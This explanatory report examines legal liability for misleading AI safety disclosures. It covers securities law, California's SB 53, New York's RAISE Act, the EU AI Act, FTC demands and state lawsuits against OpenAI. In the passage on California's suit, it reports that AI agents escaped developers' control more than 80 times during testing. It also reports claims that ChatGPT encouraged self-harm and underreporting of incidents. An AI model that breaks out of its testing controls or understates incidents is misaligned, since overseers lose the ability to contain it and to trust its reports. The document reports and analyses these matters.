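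Securities fraud requires more proof. Under the main US rule, Rule 10b-5, someone must have intentionally or, in most courts, recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v Moab* that silence alone does not break the rule's ban on misleading statements, but an omission does if it turns something the company said into a half-truth. Larkfield's failure to mention the virus-planning test might have been lawful if the company had said nothing about biology, but it is much harder to defend alongside the claim that Heron 3 stays below the threshold for biological risk.

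Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts. If an engineer hid a result from the colleague who wrote the system card, an investor could lose a lawsuit even though an auditor would call the misstatement intentional. Several US courts look mainly at the people who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it, so the engineer's messages to that colleague could decide the case.

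| Law | Forbidden conduct | State of mind to prove | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own framework | None, but the law exempts reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation, for large developers | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Materially false or misleading reports to the state | Apparently none | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's attorney general |
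| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information from providers of general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| FTC Act | Material claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers | None | Usually an order to stop, then over $50,000 for each breach of the order | FTC |
| Florida's consumer law | Deceptive or unfair business practices | For a fine, that the company knew or should have known | $10,000 per violation | Florida's attorney general |
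| Rule 10b-5 | Material falsehoods or half-truths connected with trading in securities | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Damages, fines and bans from running public companies; prison for wilful violations | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors, federal prosecutors |

### One claim, two bodies of law

A developer describes the same model to regulators, customers and investors, and can break a different law each time. Pao and colleagues call this "dual misrepresentation risk". Suppose Larkfield tells New York in a confidential summary that Heron 3 scored 96% on virus planning and that its safeguards are still weak. The same week, its chief executive tells investors that no Larkfield model could meaningfully help anyone make a weapon. If the summary is accurate, the statement to investors is probably false, and the summary is evidence of what the company knew when the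 chief executive spoke. If Larkfield had also hidden the score from New York, it could face a fine under the RAISE Act in addition to a lawsuit from investors.

Investors have already used this kind of comparison against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but had to give regulators a fuller account. The court compared the two accounts and, in March 2025, let key parts of the investors' case proceed. It found the differences sufficient to allege both that the statements were false and that Cruise had the necessary state of mind. The investors did not have to prove either at that stage.

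The court also held that investors could sue over the description of the cars as "Level 4", which has a technical definition in an industry standard, but not over "fully driverless", because a reasonable investor would take that to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. A court might treat an AI developer's threshold like "Level 4". It might dismiss "Heron 3 is safe" as vague sales talk, but "Heron 3 is below our threshold for biological risk" relies on a published definition, so lawyers can check the claim against test records.

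Several earlier fraud cases over AI products involved false results or staged performance. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's review of such cases, describes how the former chief executive of Kubient allegedly fabricated results for software meant to detect fake advertising views. He pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.

Prosecutors and the SEC also accuse Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising over $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases without human help. They allege that contractors did the work by hand and that Saniger had his team put investors' orders first so that the app seemed to work smoothly. He has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel considered this the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement.

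These cases concerned how well a product worked, so they don't show how a court would treat a false claim about danger. The legal question would be much the same, though, if the claim affected what investors paid. Investors filed 16 class actions related to AI in 2025, up from seven in 2023, according to Cornerstone Research figures quoted by Quinn Emanuel.

A developer that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule. Before the sale, it must file a registration statement, and investors can recover losses caused by a material misstatement in that filing without proving that the company knew it was false. According to a Reuters story carried in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), OpenAI is preparing for a public listing. If it copied a sentence from a system card into its registration statement, a material error in that sentence could make it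 liable for investors' losses, even if the mistake was honest.

### The federal investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands (legally binding requests for evidence), according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

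The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and ask for records of safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relies on reporting by Axios, says the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. It reports that the agency is examining whether the companies made misleading claims about safety or capabilities, and whether unpredictable AI behaviour could harm users. An FTC lawyer could check for misleading claims by comparing the marketing with the incident records, as a reviewer would compare a sales page with a system card.

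The FTC can demand documents from a company without accusing it of wrongdoing. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press's request for comment.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued first, filing against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In November, California sued over the Hugging Face attack.

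The suits combine two kinds of claim that need different evidence. To show that OpenAI made a deceptive statement about safety, a state has to prove what the company said and why it was likely to mislead people. To show that ChatGPT harmed someone, the state has to connect the product to the injury. OpenAI could lose on the first claim and win on the second, since an advertisement can be misleading even if the product did not cause a particular death.

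Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to parents, in advertisements that did not disclose that it can make mistakes. The complaint opens with OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", according to News From The States.

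The claim that a product was built with safety in mind will be hard to prove false, because a company can have safety in mind and still build something dangerous. A specific promise about what a parental control blocks would be easier to test.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT was responsible for a shooting at Florida State University, saying the chatbot only provided factual information.

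The eight states similarly allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of knowingly misleading the public. The harms they allege include dangerous medical advice and the reinforcement of delusions. OpenAI replied that it has introduced protections for different age groups and will keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

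Besides fines, the states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. This goes far beyond correcting a false statement, and a judge could easily find that OpenAI misled customers but still refuse to restrict its research.

California's case is the closest to a dispute over safety documentation because the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a republished NPR story.

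The two numbers may not contradict each other. OpenAI may have used a broader definition of "lost control" for the number it gave the state, or it may still have been investigating some cases when it published its own list. To find out, a reviewer would need a dated list of all the incidents and would check whether OpenAI had ever implied that its public list was complete.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not given the state the detail it sought. In the complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted descriptions of some incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and notified the affected organisations.

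The Vanguard USA describes claims for public nuisance and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, but no separate claim under SB 53. The competition law suits Bonta's aims better than SB 53 in some ways. It has no good-faith exception, and it lets a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

### Information requests in Europe

The European AI Office gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can ask a provider for documents, and it may hold a structured discussion with the provider before sending a formal request. In the request, the Office must explain why it wants the documents, set a deadline and warn of the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

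The Office does not have to announce its requests, so outsiders may not know which developers have received one. A reviewer inside a company could ask to see any request together with the answer. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond.

### Whether liability makes developers say less

Lawyers can reduce a developer's legal risk by making its safety documentation less informative. Pao and colleagues advise companies to use plain, non-technical language in public statements because courts are less likely to measure it against a legal or industry definition. They also recommend looking for words such as "all" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. Following this advice, Larkfield might replace "62%, below our limit of 65%" with "our testing supports responsible deployment", which would be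 legally safer but nearly useless to a reviewer.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that this danger is real. In 2009 Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk reported that companies provided less information after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Congress gave companies more protection for forecasts in 1995, and Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that more high-technology companies issued forecasts after the change. The technology boom could explain some of the increase, but the result is a good argument for protecting honest statements, as SB 53 does.

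Both studies concern information that companies chose to publish. SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish a safety framework and, for each new frontier model, a transparency report, so they cannot respond to the threat of a lawsuit by publishing nothing. If a large developer weakens its framework, it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

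Mandatory disclosure does less to prevent vagueness, because the developer still decides how much detail to give about a test. SB 53 may even encourage weaker promises, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. Promising to "consider appropriate safeguards" is therefore less risky than promising not to launch. The good-faith exception does not reduce this risk, because it covers false statements and not broken promises.

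Liability is probably not the main cause of vague system cards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already leaving out important test details in spring 2025, months before California passed SB 53. Fear of lawsuits under consumer or securities law could have contributed, but so could haste, commercial secrecy and the lack of agreed standards.

The AI developer xAI has challenged a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality and reliability. xAI appealed the ruling.

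Liability may also improve the records that reviewers see. Pao and colleagues tell companies to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it. A developer that followed this advice might publish a vaguer system card but keep a dated file of the evidence for every sentence. This would help reviewers who had access to the file, but the public would learn less. Connecticut's new law will also require large developers to give their directors quarterly summaries of anonymous staff reports about catastrophic risk. These summaries could be useful records too, since they would make it hard for directors to claim later that they hadn't known about the reported concerns.

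### California's recommendations

The most direct way to fix vague reports is to specify what they must contain. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the expert report that California released in November 2026, moves toward this by proposing that the state set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If such a standard required developers to report the number of questions, the model version and every score, Larkfield could no longer avoid risk by leaving them out.

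The panel also wants developers to report more incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit that work. In an emergency, officials could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, though UA.News reports that the developer could challenge the order in court.

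Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's contribution on independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, according to CalMatters. The panel dealt only with catastrophic risk, so its proposals would not cover most of the harms in the Florida suit.

The panel's proposal to cut the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours would make honest mistakes more likely, because a developer may not yet know which systems its model reached. A developer that feared a fine for every early error would have a reason to report as little as possible. Lawmakers could keep the good-faith exception for the first report and require a dated correction once staff learn more. Reviewers could then compare that date with internal messages to see how long the company had known before correcting the report.
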